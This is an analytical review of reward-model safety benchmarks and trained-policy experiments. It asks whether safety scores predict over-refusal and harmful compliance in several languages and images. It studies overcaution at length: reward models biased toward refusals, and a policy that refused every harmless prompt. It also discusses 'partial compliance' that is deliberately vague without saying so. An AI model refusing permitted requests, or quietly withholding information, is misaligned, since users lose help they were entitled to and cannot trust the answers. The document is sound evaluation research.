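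The weights also determine which kind of failure looks worse. Qwen's published average is 16 points above Ziya's and 22 above UltraRM's, but Qwen comes last of the eight models if harmful and harmless prompts count equally. UltraRM preferred the refusal on only 18 of the 100 dangerous requests, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to training that focused on helpfulness with little attention to safety.

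### One refusal against three compliant answers

RewardBench 2's safety section has 450 items, all of which Malik and colleagues say they checked by hand. By their description, each item has one noncompliant answer, which is correct, and three compliant ones, so a reward model that always preferred the noncompliant answer would score 100%. They say the section tests whether reward models "correctly comply with or refuse" risky prompts, but complying earns no credit on any item.

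The prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset about requests that a language model should decline. Malik and colleagues tried to avoid controversy by leaving out several of its categories, including subjective questions and requests that treat the model as a person. Their grading rules accept a partial refusal in some cases.

Compliant answers were difficult to get because most recent models declined these prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore included weaker models and deliberately permissive ones, such as Dolphin 2.0 Mistral 7B, and used system prompts to discourage refusals from other models. This may have made the compliant answers worse in other ways, which would let a reward model pick the refusal on writing quality alone.

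The 21 models in the paper's main table score between 88.1 and 96.9 on this section, where random guessing would score 25. The six generative judges average 90.1 and the other 15 models 93.3. This gap could mean that the judges are worse at recognizing harm, or that they consider some of the requests acceptable. Another possibility, mentioned by Malik and colleagues, is that safety filters on commercial models blocked some of the prompts. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

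The same ambiguity affects the paper's advice on training data. For each of five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, reward models trained on Skywork's preference pairs scored 5 to 9 points higher on safety than those trained on Tulu's. Malik and colleagues conclude that the Skywork data is particularly helpful for safety. They may be right, but data that simply taught a reward model to score refusals higher would produce the same gain. Testing the reward models on a few hundred harmless prompts would show which explanation is correct.

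### The tattoo gun

In the paper's example of a safety item, a user who plans to make a homemade tattoo gun asks for a detailed guide. The chosen answer is a refusal that lists infection, scarring and disease transmission as risks. The three rejected answers explain how to build the gun.

A reasonable case for refusing is that a badly made machine can injure someone, the user may tattoo other people, and a detailed guide from an assistant could make the project seem safer than it is. But the person most at risk is usually the one asking, and adults get help with plenty of risky hobbies. Someone who has already decided to build the machine might also be safer with advice on needles and sterilization.

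Many people would probably prefer an answer that explains the infection risk, recommends buying a proper machine, and covers hygiene for those who go ahead anyway, but the item doesn't include one. The label could still be right for these four answers, since one of the rejected guides calls the project "exciting and fun." But a reward model trained on many such comparisons may learn to favor refusals whenever a request involves some danger, which is a much broader rule than most people would accept.

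Items like this one also make high scores harder to interpret. If a tenth of the 450 prompts were as debatable as the tattoo gun, a reward model that rated the helpful answer higher on all of them would score 90 at most. One that scored 97 would be more cautious, but whether it was better would depend on the developer's policy. The leading models' scores differ by about this much.

Similar disagreements arose over M-RewardBench's safety items. Some native speakers preferred a harmful answer to a refusal, and Gureja and colleagues revised those choices. The revisions kept the labels consistent with what the test is meant to measure, but they also removed evidence about which refusals people in different countries consider justified.

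### Harder prompts and other languages in MM-Eval

MM-Eval's 914 safety pairs cover ten languages, with about 90 in each. The chosen answer is always a refusal, so a reward model that always prefers refusals would again score 100%. Son and colleagues took the harmful prompts and answers from WildGuard, a test set with many adversarial prompts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals, which explain in detail why it is declining.

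The refusals are more fluent than the machine-translated answers. Son and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine the labels, because the chosen answer is then better in both safety and language. The labels are fine, but the difference in fluency makes it unclear why a reward model chose correctly. A model that can't recognize harm in Thai could still pick the refusal because it reads better.

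Despite this help, eight of the 12 models score below 50%. GPT-3.5 Turbo has the lowest average, at 7.8%. The table shows six of the others. Basque, Galician and Swahili are the low-resource languages in this part of the test.

| Model | English | Galician | Basque | Swahili | Thai | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 91.3 | 86.5 | 64.5 | 65.6 | 78.0 | 81.7 |
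| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 78.3 | 77.5 | 43.0 | 40.9 | 58.2 | 64.1 |
| Prometheus2-8x7B | 89.2 | 73.1 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 58.1 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4-0125 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 33.3 | 37.6 | 39.6 | 42.6 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B RM | 15.2 | 9.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 | 80.2 | 40.4 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 22.8 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 14.3 | 14.4 |

FsfairX scored 87.8% on RewardBench's safety section but averaged 14.4% across ten languages on MM-Eval's safety pairs. Other languages explain little of this drop, because FsfairX scored only 22.8% on MM-Eval's English pairs. That is 65 points below its RewardBench score and only about 8 points above the ten-language average.

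RewardBench's harmless prompts can't explain the 65-point gap either. Even if FsfairX got all of them right, it must have scored the refusal higher on at least 82% of RewardBench's harmful prompts to average 87.8. Son and colleagues suspect that the adversarial prompts cause the low scores. That is plausible, but the answers also differ between the tests. Perhaps FsfairX gives lower scores to refusals with long explanations, or the harmful answers in WildGuard are unusually well written. Testing FsfairX on plain versions of the same requests, with the same answers, would show how much the adversarial wording matters.

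Skywork's classifier scores 91.3% in English, so the task is possible. URM also does fairly well, but its developers started from Skywork's model, so it isn't an independent success.

Language affects FsfairX less. Its accuracy falls from 22.8% in English to 7.5% in Swahili, a larger gap than chance would explain with about 90 pairs per language. Its accuracy in Italian is 18.9%, and the difference from English is well within the margin of error.

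Language has the opposite effect on Tulu 2.5 13B RM, which prefers the refusal on 15% of the English pairs and 80% of the Thai ones. It was trained mostly on English, so it is unlikely to recognize harm better in Thai. More likely, it rewards the helpfulness of a harmful answer when it can process the language well, and fluency or some other surface feature when it can't. Its Thai score would then be weak evidence of how it would treat harmful answers written in good Thai.

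### The loss in low-resource languages

Son and colleagues report that, averaged over all models, safety accuracy was 18.4% lower in low-resource languages than in English. Because refusal is always correct in these pairs, the lower accuracy means the models preferred the harmful answer more often. The true loss may be larger, since the refusals' fluency probably helps models choose correctly most where machine translation is worst.

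The gap varies widely between models. The five classifiers average 47% accuracy in English and 36% in the three low-resource languages, while the four OpenAI judges average 33% and 28%. Prometheus2-8x7B drops by 42 points. Most of the loss comes from Basque and Swahili. GPT-4 and URM do about as well in Galician as in English, perhaps because Galician resembles Portuguese and Spanish. A single figure for low-resource languages would therefore overstate the loss in some languages and understate it in others.

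M-RewardBench allows a cleaner comparison because its safety pairs are the same in every language. The ten best models on the benchmark lose an average of 6 points on safety outside English. The largest drops are 11.7 points for BTRM-Qwen-2-7B, 11.5 for Tulu 2 13B DPO and 9.6 for Command R+. GPT-4 Turbo, Aya Expanse 32B and URM lose a little over 3 points each, and Llama 3 70B gains 2.9.

These figures don't show whether the errors fall on harmful or harmless prompts. M-RewardBench inherits RewardBench's mix of the two, and Gureja and colleagues report one safety score for both. If each pair counts equally, BTRM's drop could come from losing 18 points on harmful prompts alone or 35 points on harmless ones alone. In the first case, a policy trained on BTRM's scores in Hindi or Greek might give dangerous help more often than in English. In the second, it might refuse ordinary questions. A developer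 would need to know which kind of error caused the drop, because the remedies are opposite.

Llama 3 70B's improvement in other languages might also come from either better judgment or just more caution. It scored 69.2 on RewardBench's safety section in English, low enough that a general shift toward refusing would raise its average.

### Bias and memes in Multimodal RewardBench

The 1,008 safety items in Multimodal RewardBench cover social bias and hateful memes, and none involves refusing a harmful request. Yasunaga and colleagues took 508 bias items from a dataset called PAIRS and 500 meme items from Hateful Memes. A typical bias item shows a photograph of a person and asks whether the person is rich or poor. The correct answer is always "unclear," because appearance alone isn't enough to tell. A typical meme item asks whether the meme is mean, and the correct answer is yes or no.

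| Judge | Bias | Memes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.5 | 58.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Aria | 46.1 | 54.4 |
| Molmo 7B | 34.8 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 20.9 | 50.4 |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 20.1 | 50.0 |

The bias scores range from 20% to 95%, while no judge gets far above chance on the memes, and averaging the two would hide this difference. Bias scores near 20% are well below chance, so those judges consistently prefer a definite guess about the person to an answer that says the picture doesn't show it. This might reflect prejudice or a general tendency to score noncommittal answers lower.

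High scores are ambiguous for a similar reason. A judge that always preferred "unclear" would get 100% on the bias items, because none of them has a photograph that supports a definite answer, such as one of a uniformed firefighter with a question about the person's job. A reward model that always preferred refusal would likewise get 100% on RewardBench 2. A policy trained with a high-scoring judge could learn to avoid guessing about people's wealth, or to avoid saying anything definite about people.

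Since the released version leaves out the memes, a recent model's safety score may measure only how often it prefers "unclear." Yasunaga and colleagues list refusals, sexual content and harmful responses as subjects for future versions, and say few suitable datasets existed. A developer choosing a reward model for a vision-language assistant can't rely on this score to predict whether the model would reward, for example, helping someone identify a stranger from a photograph.

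### What kind of refusal people prefer

All of these tests treat declining as a single kind of behavior, apart from the partial refusals that RewardBench 2 sometimes accepts. In practice, an assistant can decline a request in several ways, and users react to them very differently. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared four ways of holding back with full compliance:

- a direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
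- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection, which declines but offers something related
- partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details and never says that it is refusing

In the study, 480 people each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot, giving 3,840 ratings. Each exchange came with a motivation for the participant to imagine. For instance, a request for classic jokes might be for a light-hearted coffee-table book or for material to use against a group of people. GPT-4o had written the responses in advance.

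Participants liked full compliance best, whatever motivation they had been asked to imagine. Of the other four responses, they preferred partial compliance, which reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with direct refusal. The imagined motivation had almost no effect on the ratings, and how well the response matched the participant's expectations mattered much more.

Zheng and colleagues also examined nine language models and six reward models. The language models mostly refused, either directly or with an explanation, and rarely complied partially. The reward models undervalued partial compliance relative to users' ratings and often favored the direct and explained refusals that the language models already gave. Training with these scores would tend to preserve a style that users dislike.

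The study is weaker evidence about clearly dangerous requests. Zheng and colleagues chose requests that look neutral without context and excluded copyright violations because those are usually unambiguous. Most people would expect an assistant to share some classic jokes, so the participants' annoyance at a refusal is understandable. The participants were also only pretending to have bad intentions. That they still approved of full compliance in that role shows why user satisfaction can't supply the labels for harmful prompts, because the people an answer puts at risk often aren't the ones rating it.

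Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as an answer that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete. A user may not realize that the assistant is holding something back, which could be dangerous if the question is about medicine or chemicals. Satisfaction ratings may not reflect this drawback. An assistant that gave the general information and said openly what it was leaving out might keep most of the benefit, but this wasn't one of the five responses tested.

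A pair with a flat refusal and a fully compliant answer can't measure any of this. RewardBench 2's four-answer format could, if some items included a careful partial answer, a flat refusal and a detailed harmful answer. For the tattoo gun, a reward model would then have to score safety advice above both the refusal and the full instructions, so a preference for refusing would no longer be enough.

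### Separate scores for opposite errors

A reward model's average score depends on how well it tells harmful prompts from harmless ones, and also on whether it leans the right way, toward refusals or toward answers. Suppose the refusal's score minus the answer's score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and averages +1 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones. The reward model then scores the right response higher 84% of the time on each kind of prompt.

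Adding 1 to the score of every refusal makes the model no better at recognizing harm, but it raises accuracy on harmful prompts to 98% and lowers accuracy on harmless ones to 50%. The effect on the model's safety score depends on the test.

| How the test combines the prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts only, as in MM-Eval | 84 | 98 |
| RewardBench, with the weights behind its published averages | 84 | 88 |
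| RewardBench, with every pair counted once | 84 | 82 |
| Harmful and harmless prompts weighted equally | 84 | 74 |

With the published weights, the score rises even though the model now rates refusals above answers for half of all harmless requests. A developer who picked the higher-scoring version would get the more restrictive one. How much this raises a policy's refusal rate also depends on how often the policy refused before training and on the strength of the KL penalty.

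Equal weights remove the advantage of always refusing, but a good score on one type of pair can still offset a poor score on the other. In Lambert and colleagues' results, UltraRM and Zephyr 7B Gemma favor answering and have equal-weight averages of 67.0 and 66.6, while Qwen favors refusing and has 64.0. The averages are similar even though the models would probably push a policy in opposite directions.

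Benchmarks should therefore report accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately, for each language with enough items. RewardBench's published scores already make this possible in English, as the recalculated table shows, and M-RewardBench could do it without new prompts. Publishing the average score gap between refusals and answers for each kind of prompt would also help, since the size of the gap affects PPO training.

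RewardBench 2 and MM-Eval would need new items, and the most useful would be harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones, with a good answer as the chosen response and a polite refusal as the rejected one. In languages other than English, native speakers should write these prompts, because a word may sound alarming in English but not in Korean, or the reverse. About 250 harmless prompts would be enough to measure an accuracy of 90% to within 4 points. With 90 prompts, as many as MM-Eval has for each language, the margin would be about 6 points.

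Disputed requests, such as the one about the tattoo gun, don't belong in either group. A benchmark could list them separately, with the share of annotators who would refuse each one. It could also report how often each reward model scores the refusal higher, without counting either choice as an error. Developers could then compare that rate with their own policy.

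## Whether safety scores predict refusals and harmful answers in trained models

A direct test would train the same policy with reward models that have different safety scores, then count how often each trained policy refuses harmless requests and helps with harmful ones. No such experiment has come to light in work from 2025 and 2026, so the link between safety scores and trained behavior is still unmeasured. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes RM-Bench scores as highly correlated with policy quality, but the RM-Bench study trained only four policies and reported no separate correlation for safety. The closest evidence comes from experiments that vary the reward in some other way and measure both refusals of harmless requests and help with harmful ones.

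### Tests of trained models

Most measurements of over-refusal use XSTest or OR-Bench. XSTest, which also supplied prompts for RewardBench, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. OR-Bench is a much larger collection of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, with a hard subset of 1,319. Researchers usually use a language model to label refusals. To measure harmful compliance, they send the policy harmful requests, such as those in HarmBench, and use a classifier or language model to label the answers that give harmful help.

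The choice of test can change which model looks worse. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran a large set of open models on OR-Bench and XSTest. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench but 1.6% on XSTest, while Teuken, a European model, refused 4.6% on OR-Bench and 11.1% on XSTest. Across the 22 models in their published table, refusal rates on the two tests correlate at only 0.21, or at 0.73 without Airavata. The XSTest rates also look too low, because they are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests that the researchers divided by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 safe ones. If so, the 4.2% listed for Llama-3-8B should be 7.6%.

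Al Hasan and Biswas report a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance, and conclude that a model's refusal rate barely predicts how often it gives harmful help. That result depends on one model, Airavata, which refused harmless prompts more often than any other model and still gave harmful help on 11.7% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Without Airavata, the published figures give a correlation of −0.38, so models that refused more tended to give harmful help less often, though the relationship isn't statistically significant. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, refusing 0.8% of the harmless prompts and giving harmful help on 0.2% of the toxic ones.

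### Two judges with nearly equal scores

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using either Jev, a commercial model, or WildGuard, an open classifier, as the safety judge that supplied the reward. Each judge estimates the probability that an answer is harmful and the probability that it is a refusal. The reward was one minus the probability of harm on harmful prompts, which made up 40% of the training set, and one minus the probability of refusal on borderline and ordinary prompts.

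The judges, Jev and WildGuard, were almost equally good at recognizing harmful answers in a human-labeled set, with F1 scores of 0.768 and 0.763. F1 accounts for both missed harm and false alarms. The table shows the trained policies' results in percent, with two runs per reward that differed only in random seed. It also includes two variations on Jev's reward and a second policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

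| Policy and reward | Harmful help, HarmBench | Needless refusals, XSTest | Needless refusals, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 28.7 | 8.0 | 28.7 |
| Llama, Jev | 4.0 / 15.3 | 6.0 / 7.2 | 25.6 / 15.7 |
| Llama, WildGuard | 4.0 / 6.3 | 9.6 / 9.6 | 59.1 / 19.6 |
| Llama, Jev rounded to 0 or 1 | 16.3 / 16.7 | 4.8 / 2.8 | 9.0 / 24.0 |
| Llama, Jev plus GPT-4o mini | 2.3 / 9.7 | 8.0 / 5.2 | 49.7 / 39.3 |
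| Qwen before training | 24.0 | 8.4 | 17.9 |
| Qwen, Jev | 5.3 / 4.7 | 10.0 / 20.8 | 47.8 / 76.9 |

Lee and colleagues trained two runs for each of ten combinations of policy and reward. On average, the two runs of a combination ended 23 percentage points apart on OR-Bench-Hard and 5 points apart on HarmBench. With WildGuard's reward, for example, one run refused 59% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts and the other 20%. Two runs per judge are therefore too few to show which judge causes more over-refusal, or whether the judges' F1 scores predict it.

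The effect of training on refusals also depends on the starting policy. Training on Jev's probabilities lowered Llama's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard but raised Qwen's from 18% to 48% in one run and 77% in the other. (The Qwen runs used a newer version of Jev, but the two versions gave the same verdict on at least 98% of test items.) A score that describes only the reward model can't predict both results.

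The form of the reward mattered even with the same judge. When Lee and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to every answer that Jev considered less than 50% likely to be harmful and 0 to the rest, the trained model gave harmful help on 16 to 17% of HarmBench requests. For 92% of the harmful prompts, all eight sampled answers received the same reward, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. When they used Jev's probabilities as the reward instead, that share was 70 to 75%. Jev's accuracy at the 50% threshold is the same either way, so testing it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

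In another variation, Jev passed the answers it was unsure about to GPT-4o mini. A later audit found that GPT-4o mini flagged 58% of the harmless answers among these as harmful. In both runs, Llama refused much more often on OR-Bench-Hard than with Jev alone, which is some evidence that false alarms in the reward lead to over-refusal. Qwen's refusals rose in one run and fell in the other.

### The top safety score on RewardBench

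Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, built a classifier called RAMO, whose safety score of 95.1 was the highest on RewardBench in January 2025. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier that scored 92.7 and trained it on 1,000 more pairs of answers. To label each pair, they picked the five rules from a list of 100 safety rules that best separated the two answers, and had a language model rate both answers on those five.

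RAMO had a higher safety score than the Skywork model but judged harmless prompts less accurately. The published scores for each group of prompts imply that accuracy on the 490 harmful prompts rose from 90.8% with the Skywork model to 96.1% with RAMO, while accuracy on the 250 harmless prompts fell from 96.4% to 93.2%. RAMO preferred a refusal on 17 harmless prompts, compared with 9 for the Skywork model.

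Li, Gao and colleagues then used RAMO in PPO to train two Llama 3.2 models. Average SafetyBench scores rose from 54.2 to 56.8 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 76.7 to 77.4 for the 3-billion-parameter model. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't measure how often a policy refuses or gives harmful answers. Over-refusal was especially worth checking because RAMO is worse on harmless prompts. The researchers also didn't train a policy with the original Skywork classifier, which might have done just as well.

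### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, compares different sources of reward more thoroughly. It starts from a written policy that sorts requests into those the model should answer, those it should refuse briefly, and messages about self-harm, which it should answer with an empathetic refusal.

A language model, the grader, checks each answer against a list of yes-or-no statements, such as that it contains a short apology, uses judgmental language or includes disallowed content. The grader's probability of "yes" turns each statement into a number. The researchers also combine the statements into five grades, from ideal to disallowed, and calculate a probability for each grade. This gives between 18 and 23 numbers per answer, depending on the kind of request. They add a weighted sum of these numbers to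 the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i$$

Here φ_i are the numbers from the grader and w_i are the weights. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, one ideal and the others flawed in known ways. For each pair of answers, they minimized

$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better}))$$

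This loss is zero only when the better answer leads by at least 1. If the helpfulness model scores a harmful answer 2.0 and a proper refusal 1.5, the rules have to favor the refusal by at least 1.5 to bring the loss to zero. The method therefore sets a minimum gap between scores, while ranking accuracy measures only which answer scores higher. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

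They compared the resulting policy with two others trained by PPO. One used only helpfulness data. For the other, the reward model's training data included experienced annotators' ratings of answers to the same safety prompts. The table shows failure rates in percent. The human ratings cover a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the WildChat figures cover 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, and the XSTest figures cover 198 safe prompts.

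| Training data or reward | Harmful content, human ratings | Needless refusals, human ratings | Harmful content, WildChat | Needless refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4 | 1.9 | 30.7 | 0.5 |
| Human safety ratings | 0.0 | 15.3 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Rules | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

Mu and colleagues' main result is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of answers without harmful content and the share of harmless prompts that the policy answers. On the human ratings, the policy trained with the rules scores 97.1, the one trained for helpfulness alone scores 95.8, and the one trained with human safety data scores 91.7.

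Surprisingly, the helpfulness-only policy, which had no safety training, beat the one trained with human safety data, probably because the first share includes answers to harmless prompts. The percentages are consistent with 330 rated answers, 268 of them to harmless prompts. If all of the helpfulness-only policy's harmful answers were to the other 62 prompts, it gave harmful content on 34% of those, close to its 31% on WildChat. Applying the same formula to the WildChat and XSTest columns gives 97.7 for the rules, 97.6 for human data and 81.7 for helpfulness alone. The rules and human data are therefore tied overall on these public prompts. The rules led to fewer needless refusals but more harmful answers, so which policy is better depends on which mistake matters more.

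These policies also learned from different example answers before PPO, so the reward wasn't the only difference between them. In tests with a smaller policy, keeping the rule-based method's example answers but removing the rules from the reward improved safety only moderately. Keeping the rules but removing the examples produced a safe policy that refused more often. Some of the good balance between safety and refusals therefore comes from the examples.

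### Ranking errors and the policies they produced

Mu and colleagues also varied the size of the grader, which changed how often the total reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one. The table shows these error rates in percent.

| Grader | Prompts to refuse briefly | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 5.2 | 32.7 |
| Small | 0.9 | 17.3 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Large | 0.3 | 1.5 |

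Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests, while their safety stayed about the same. A plausible explanation is that ranking errors on harmless prompts cause needless refusals, and that errors on harmful prompts were too rare with any grader to make much difference. This is the best available evidence that ranking accuracy predicts safety behavior, and it is also a reason to report accuracy on harmless and harmful prompts separately. But it comes from four graders from one company, and the ranking errors were measured on synthetic answers like those the researchers used to set the weights. It doesn't show that a RewardBench safety score would predict safety behavior as well.

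The first time Mu and colleagues ran PPO with the human safety ratings, the policy refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. The annotators had included a badly rated refusal for only a third of the harmless prompts, so the data had three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The reward model therefore scored refusals of harmless requests almost as high as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of its training data. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a refusal rated as a bad answer to every harmless prompt.

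A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still lead a policy to refuse harmless prompts, if it scores refusals and answers to those prompts almost equally. Suppose it scores refusals 2 points higher than answers on harmful prompts and 0.1 points lower on harmless ones, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. Compared with answering everything, refusing everything raises the average score by 0.95 points, while refusing only the harmful prompts raises it by 1.0. The policy therefore gains only 0.05 points from learning to tell the two kinds apart.

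### Adding a refusal judge to a general reward model

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) tried to reduce over-refusal by having the model consider harmful interpretations of a request before it answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, they used OpenAI's moderation tool to score the reasoning and the answer separately. The model earned a capped reward for reasoning that explored the harmful request and another reward for a safe final answer.

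On harmless prompts, the reward was the average of two scores. One came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a general reward model from the same series as the classifier that did well on M-RewardBench. The other came from GPT-5 mini, which penalized refusals.

Kim and Kumar measured safety under two methods of attack on HarmBench prompts, and compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking requests from XSTest and two other sets. They combined the two rates using the quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the squares). Their model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model trained with the same reward models but no reward for harmful reasoning, and 0.910 for a model that received a combined reward for its reasoning and answer.

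Combining the rates with a quadratic mean favors models that do very well on one and poorly on the other. A model that refuses everything would score 0.71, although its F1 score would be zero. A score of 0.930 could mean 93% on both rates, or 100% safety with 15% of harmless requests refused.

The experiment reveals little about Skywork's reward model. All three versions used both Skywork and the refusal judge, so the differences between them come from how the training assigned rewards. Skywork also never scored answers to harmful prompts, so the results can't show whether it would favor harmful help. Testing whether it encourages over-refusal would require a run without the refusal judge. Kim and Kumar's decision to add the judge suggests they were worried about over-refusal, but it isn't evidence that Skywork causes it.

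### How noise hides a correlation

The result of a direct test would depend on how reliably judges can measure over-refusal and harmful compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, judge the same answers. The over-refusal rates they measured for the tested models correlated at 0.990, but the harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. Most disagreements were over borderline answers, such as ones that give partial help after a warning. One judge found harmful compliance in 0.11% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and the other found it in 1.12%.

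Random errors in a measurement weaken its correlation with anything else. If the two judges make independent errors of about the same size, the correlation between them estimates the reliability of either one, and

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

If the true correlation between reward models' safety scores and harmful compliance were 0.8, a study using one such judge would find about 0.48, which is 0.8 times the square root of the agreement between judges (0.356). For over-refusal, the study would still find 0.80. A correlation of 0.80 is significant with seven reward models, while a correlation of 0.48 is significant only with about 18. Averaging two judges would raise 0.48 to 0.58. These figures may be too pessimistic for harmful compliance, because many of the tested models almost never gave harmful help, so there was little real difference for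 the judges to agree on.

Training runs add more noise to measurements of over-refusal than judges do. Judging from Lee and colleagues' paired runs, refusal rates on OR-Bench-Hard vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 20 points. If the real differences between reward models have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability of a single run is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2, and a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.36. Averaging four runs per reward model would raise the observed correlation to 0.57. Most validation studies of English benchmarks averaged far fewer runs than a safety study would need.

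Errors that judges share can make a reward model look better than it is. Jev confidently passed 30 harmful answers in its initial tests. Llama Guard, another safety classifier, confidently missed 15 of them, compared with about three expected if the errors were independent. WildGuard missed 16. If the judge that evaluates a policy misses the same kinds of harmful answers as the reward model that trained it, some of the harm goes uncounted. For example, policies trained with WildGuard often began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Late in one kind of training run, WildGuard passed 310 answers that the judge gpt-oss flagged as harmful. Qwen3Guard, another classifier, labelled only 18 of them unsafe.

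Human ratings don't easily settle borderline cases either. Two annotators rated 200 of Lee and colleagues' training answers, and their agreement was only 0.21 by Cohen's kappa. Al Hasan and Biswas checked 50 answers on which their judges disagreed. They report that a human sided with Llama in 47 cases and with Qwen in 41. These counts can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases, because each human label could match only one judge.

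Results also depend on whether a study counts harmful answers or how often the policy complies with harmful requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares the two during ordinary instruction training. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of harmful answers fell between the first and fifth passes through the data, while compliance rose. A model can respond to a harmful request without saying anything dangerous, so refusing less often doesn't always make it less safe.

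### The effect of prompts and training data

Some of a policy's refusals come from the mix of training prompts rather than from errors in the reward model. Mu and colleagues kept the reward the same and changed the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts in PPO training, and found that gains in safety came with more needless refusals. Using more safety prompts overall also made the policy safer but slightly increased needless refusals.

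Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for why over-refusal can appear even when every training label is correct. They studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Take a harmless prompt that looks dangerous, and let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the helpful answer. A small training step of size η on harmful prompts changes m by approximately

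$$\Delta m \approx \eta\, \langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; g_{\text{harmful}} \rangle$$

Each g is a gradient, the direction in which the loss on an answer rises fastest, and the brackets measure how closely two gradients align. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from harmful prompts aligned more closely with refusing the harmless prompt than with answering it. Learning to refuse harmful requests therefore pushes the model toward refusing similar-looking harmless ones. The same could happen in reinforcement learning even with a perfect reward model, though Chen and colleagues analyzed only fine-tuning.

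Better training pairs can counteract over-refusal. NVIDIA's data for the reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* includes harmless prompts where the rejected answer is a needless refusal, and harmful prompts where the rejected answer is harmful. This avoids the gap that made OpenAI's first policy trained on human data refuse everything.

Most experiments change both the prompts and the reward, so it is hard to say how much each contributes to the outcome. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) compares GRPO on a mix of safety and general prompts with GRPO on general prompts alone, using the same judge, Qwen3-32B. But the judge scores safety only on the safety prompts, so removing them also removes safety from the reward. In a cleaner design, OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two models with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other post-training data, one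 trained to refuse and one trained to give the most helpful safe answer. A similar design with several reward models, and several runs for each, would directly test whether safety scores predict refusals and harmful answers.

### Other languages and images

An English safety score is even harder to interpret for a policy that will be used in Swahili or with photographs, partly because the effect of a reward model's mistake depends on how often the policy refused before training. If the policy initially refuses more harmless requests in Swahili than in English, the same mistake in both languages can leave Swahili speakers with a much more restrictive assistant than English speakers have.

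Mu and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Kim and Kumar don't report results by language, so the trained policies described here can't show whether safety scores predict refusals and harmful answers in languages other than English. Al Hasan and Biswas included models made for Indian, Korean and Japanese users but tested all of them in English. Airavata's many refusals and harmful answers might partly reflect weak English, and it could behave quite differently in Hindi.

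The right answer can also depend on the user's country. In one of OpenAI's experiments, for messages about self-harm, some annotators preferred replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people elsewhere. A reward model trained on those ratings could score well on an American test, while a policy trained with it learns to give unhelpful advice to users in other countries.

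For images, developers may not want the kind of refusal that text benchmarks reward. The labelling instructions in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on safety training with images, give a bare refusal 0 for harmlessness and give 2 or 3 only to answers that explain the danger and help reduce it. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to score a careful explanation above a bare refusal, a preference that RewardBench's safety pairs can't test.
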